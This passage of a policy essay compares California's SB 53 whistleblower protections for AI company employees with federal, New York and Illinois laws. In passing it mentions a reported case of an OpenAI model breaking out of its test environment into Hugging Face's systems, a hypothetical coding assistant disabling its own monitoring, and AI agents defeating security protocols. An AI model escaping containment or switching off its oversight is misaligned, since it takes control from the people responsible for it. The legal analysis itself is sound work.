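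If an employee warns that a model may escape control and kill three people, the danger is not catastrophic under SB 53, so the law does not protect the warning. The Institute for Law & AI reasonably criticizes this gap, arguing that protecting warnings of critical safety incidents could have encouraged companies to prevent such incidents.

### Reasonable cause or good faith

An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and an honest, well-supported forecast can meet that standard even if it turns out to be wrong. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstated the burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to "demonstrably prove" how much damage a risk would cause. The standard uses the same words as Section 1102.5, although Luskin describes it as a departure from ordinary whistleblower law. The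 Institute for Law & AI calls the standard friendly to whistleblowers.

An employee who reports a violation can check their belief by comparing what the company did with what a rule requires, but one who reports a catastrophic risk has to estimate how many people might be injured by an event that has never happened. The Institute considers this extremely difficult for AI, where the risks are new and uncertain, and fears it will discourage reporting. Luskin adds that companies will interpret each qualification narrowly in court, which makes cases long and expensive. This is a stronger objection than Rosenberg's, because employees may stay silent even when they would eventually have won.

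Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who advised signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, would have preferred a "good faith" standard, which would protect an employee who genuinely believed in the danger, however weak the evidence. Lessig thinks technical staff could rely on this standard more easily. SB 53 uses it only for the anonymous internal channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative similarly asked that the early draft explicitly protect good-faith reports about risks that later prove to be below the threshold.

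A good-faith standard would help an employee who is unsure of the numbers, but not one who correctly believes that 40 people are in danger. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, welcomed the law as an important step but noted that it leaves out smaller harms that are still serious. Only a lower threshold would cover those harms. The AI Whistleblower Initiative argued that lowering it would put little burden on companies, since they only have to inform employees of their rights and not punish them.

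A large frontier developer's own documents may make the risk easier to estimate. Its published framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If a model crosses one of these thresholds and the planned safeguards are missing, an employee can cite the company's own assessment as reasonable cause. The framework is less useful for unexpected dangers, which it may not mention.

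Wiener's main defense is that SB 53 protects reports about "a safety practice that may not violate the law". He called this a first as far as he knew, but laws for other industries already protected such reports. It is still a real change for covered employees at AI companies in California.

### The trade groups' opposite complaint

The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups thought the test was too loose. Their September letter opposing separate whistleblower rules for AI also called the test's terms "inherently subjective". The groups argued that the law needed a bright line because researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. They thought existing law had one because it depends on whether an action is illegal.

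The groups are right that "specific and substantial danger" is open to interpretation. But they also claimed that existing law already covered AI safety, which isn't true for dangers that break no law. They cited a California law on unsafe working conditions, which is about workers' safety, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which mainly concerns fraud. They also asked for a clear rule based on illegality, which would have removed the protection the bill's sponsors wanted to add.

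*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the final vote, describes how an employee facing dismissal might exploit the vagueness. The employee could file a weak claim and obtain a court order by showing "reasonable cause", and the order might delay the dismissal for months. The post calls this a "layoff shield" and proposes that courts require some initial evidence linking the report to the dismissal.

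The risk is real, but the post exaggerates how easily an employee could do this. To get a court order, the employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules, which requires signs of retaliation as well as a danger. The order also cannot stop the company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct.

Both sides may be right about the effects of unclear wording. An employee who wants to stay at the company may decide not to report, because they have a lot to lose if they misjudge the threshold. Someone who expects to be dismissed anyway risks much less by filing a doubtful claim. Clearer terms would reduce both problems, whereas a higher threshold would mainly deter employees who want to stay.

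## How other laws draw the two lines

Critics of SB 53 often contrast it with laws that protect any worker who reports a serious danger, however many people it might hurt. Senators proposed such a law for AI in 2025, and New York and Illinois already have one for employers in general. Illinois has also copied both of SB 53's limits into a new AI law, but they matter much less there because the state's general law still applies.

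### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. The bill has no computing or revenue threshold, so it would apply to a hospital that uses a diagnostic model as well as to OpenAI.

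The bill would protect a freelance red-teamer, whom SB 53 leaves out. It would also stop an outside evaluation firm from punishing its own staff, but it does not clearly stop an AI company from cancelling the firm's contract, because the AI company pays the firm and not the individual testers.

Workers could report an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system, without showing that anyone might be hurt. Under SB 53, an employee who reports poor security around model weights must connect the problem to a catastrophic risk or to a breach of the transparency rules.

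They could also report an "AI violation", which covers breaches of federal law connected with AI and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls this considerably broader than SB 53 and arguably better suited to risks as uncertain as those of frontier AI.

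Under the bill, a report about a danger must concern a failure to respond to it, which is narrower than their description of the bill as protecting employees who disclose a danger. An engineer who is the first to notice a problem and tells a manager the same day may have no failure to report yet. The engineer could argue that building the model without safeguards was itself the failure, but would not need that argument under SB 53, where it is enough that the company's activities pose the danger. The bill also refers only to federal law, so a company that broke SB 53's transparency rules would not thereby commit an "AI violation".

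The AI Whistleblower Protection Act's standard of belief is close to California's. Its text bases protection on what the worker "reasonably believes", although Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers need only act in good faith.

Sayidali and colleagues describe an incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suppose an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency. Under SB 53, a covered employee would have to explain how the escape could lead to a disaster of the required size. The federal bill would set a lower threshold, requiring only a reasonable belief that the company was neglecting a substantial and specific danger. But a break-in at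 another company is not obviously a danger to public safety or national security, so the employee might not be protected even under the federal bill.

The bill is more specific than SB 53 about remedies. A successful whistleblower would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An employment contract could not waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. The worker would begin by filing a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the Secretary reached no final decision within 180 days.

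The bill allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the worker learns the relevant facts. But the initial complaint follows the procedure of the federal aviation whistleblower statute, which gives workers only 90 days to file, and a worker who misses that deadline might never get to court.

SB 53 is stronger in some respects. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and it lets a judge issue a temporary order while a case continues. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) wants Congress to add court orders where there is reasonable cause to find retaliation. It also wants a ban on using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports, and protection for people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

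PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which tracks the bill, shows it still in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where the Senate sent it the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical wording as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covered them. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

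### New York's general law

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protections of its own, so whistleblowers rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. Since an amendment took effect in January 2022, section 740 has protected workers who report something they reasonably believe either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before then, a worker had to show a violation that also created such a danger.

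The section covers former employees, and individual contractors who are not themselves employers. Workers can report to a supervisor or to a public body, which expressly includes members of Congress. Unlike SB 53, it usually requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

If the product engineer whose coding assistant has been switching off its own monitoring worked in New York instead of San Francisco, whistleblower protection would not depend on their job. They would still have to explain why the model's behavior endangers the public, but not how it could harm more than 50 people.

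AI companies with staff in New York have spent almost five years under a rule that covers every employee and many contractors. New York is therefore a good place to check whether wide protection leads workers to file many self-serving reports, as Encode's Sunny Gandhi feared.

### Illinois has both kinds of law

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", a term it defines in almost the same words as SB 53. It also uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

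In some ways the Illinois section is even narrower. It covers only dangers from frontier models, whereas California's whistleblower provisions cover foundation models of any size. It is also weakly enforced, because the act creates no right for individuals to sue and does not list retaliation among the offenses that carry a civil penalty.

But the act leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in place. That law protects any employee who tells a government agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member about a practice they believe in good faith poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It has no casualty threshold and does not require the employee to work on risk. Good faith is also an easier standard to meet than reasonable cause. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this law when they write that most states protect only reports of violations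 and name New York as the exception.

A safety researcher in Chicago would therefore have little reason to rely on the AI act's protection for reporting dangers. The act's main benefits are a notice of rights, access to the Attorney General's workplace hotline and, at large developers, an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The act also adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act protecting employees who in good faith disclose violations of the AI act. Unlike the clauses on dangers, this one does not specify who must receive the disclosure. An employee could therefore argue that it covers disclosures to a journalist, which SB 53 does not expressly protect.

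A drafting error may worry potential whistleblowers. The act exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under section 30, which concerns duties under other laws, instead of section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules. A court would probably correct the mistake, but an employee cannot be sure of that before reporting.

The same definitions matter more in California, where no general rule about dangers protects an employee who falls outside either of SB 53's limits.

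### Was protection for lawful dangers new?

Laws in New York and Illinois protected reports of lawful but unsafe practices before SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener thought might be the first law to do so. Congress had also protected such reports by federal civil servants for decades, under the same "substantial and specific danger" test. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not taken these words to require a catastrophe.

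The government dismissed Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, after she told the *Washington Post* that understaffing was making parks and parkways less safe. In deciding whether such a danger is substantial and specific, judges ask how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The board that hears civil servants' appeals ordered her reinstatement in 2011 without requiring her to have predicted a minimum number of deaths.

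The Federal Railroad Safety Act is a closer comparison because it covers private industry. Under a protection Congress added in 2007, a railroad may not punish an employee for reporting a hazardous safety or security condition in good faith. A track worker who reports a loose rail does not have to identify a broken rule or estimate how many passengers a derailment would kill, and an office clerk who reports the same rail is protected too.

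| Law | Who can report a danger that breaks no law | What they can report | Minimum harm | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Reasonable cause |
| Federal AI bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | None | Reasonable belief |
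| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Substantial and specific danger | None | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois AI act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, but only from frontier models | Same as SB 53 | Reasonable cause |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in any job | Substantial and specific danger | None | Good faith |
| Federal rail law | Railroad employees in any job | Hazardous safety or security condition | None | Good faith |

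Some safety laws are narrower. The aviation statute whose procedure the federal AI bill borrows covers contractors' staff as well as airline employees, but it protects only reports of violations, not reports of dangers that break no rule. That limit would matter more in AI than it does in aviation, where detailed rules cover most things that can go wrong.

SB 53 is therefore unusual among laws that protect people who report dangers that break no law, because it covers only certain jobs and sets a numerical threshold for the danger.

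### California since January 2026

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in the month SB 53 took effect, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's single-incident condition would probably exclude a warning about gradual harm to children. Under New York's law, the same warning would only need to describe a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

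California's new AI laws in 2026 focused on outside checks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists SB 813, which creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organizations, and AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Both laws should increase the number of outsiders who examine models for dangers. SB 53's whistleblower provisions give these outsiders little protection because they are not the developers' employees.

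Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) cited several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable", and whistleblowers could show this more easily when the governor has already described a similar danger.

The order led to recommendations in November. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarizes them. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of the summarized proposals would change the definition of a covered employee or the catastrophic-risk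 threshold.

New standards could protect more whistleblowers, because each new duty creates a new kind of violation to report. If state law required independent testing before release, any employee could report under Section 1102.5 that the company had skipped it. If the standards also applied to companies too small to count as frontier developers, employees there could report violations too.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass by a faster route, such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore not take effect until 2028.

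### The Attorney General's annual report

SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish a yearly summary of covered employees' reports to the office, beginning on 1 January 2027, and to send it to the Legislature and the governor. The summary must combine the reports, remove identifying details and leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

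The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The Attorney General's summary could add to that evidence, especially since the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. Illinois will publish less, because its emergency management agency must report on safety incidents every year from 2029 but the act does not require it to include employees' reports.

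The California figures will not include reports that employees make only inside the company or to a federal authority, or reports of violations from employees who are not covered. They also cannot count people who stayed silent because they thought they were not covered. A low number could mean that companies are handling risks well, that few people qualify for protection, or that those who do are afraid to use it.

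The Attorney General's summary may still help clarify "covered employee," the law's most uncertain definition. To count reports from covered employees, the office has to decide which of the people who wrote to it were covered. If the summary explains how the office decided, employees will have some official guidance before a court rules on the question.
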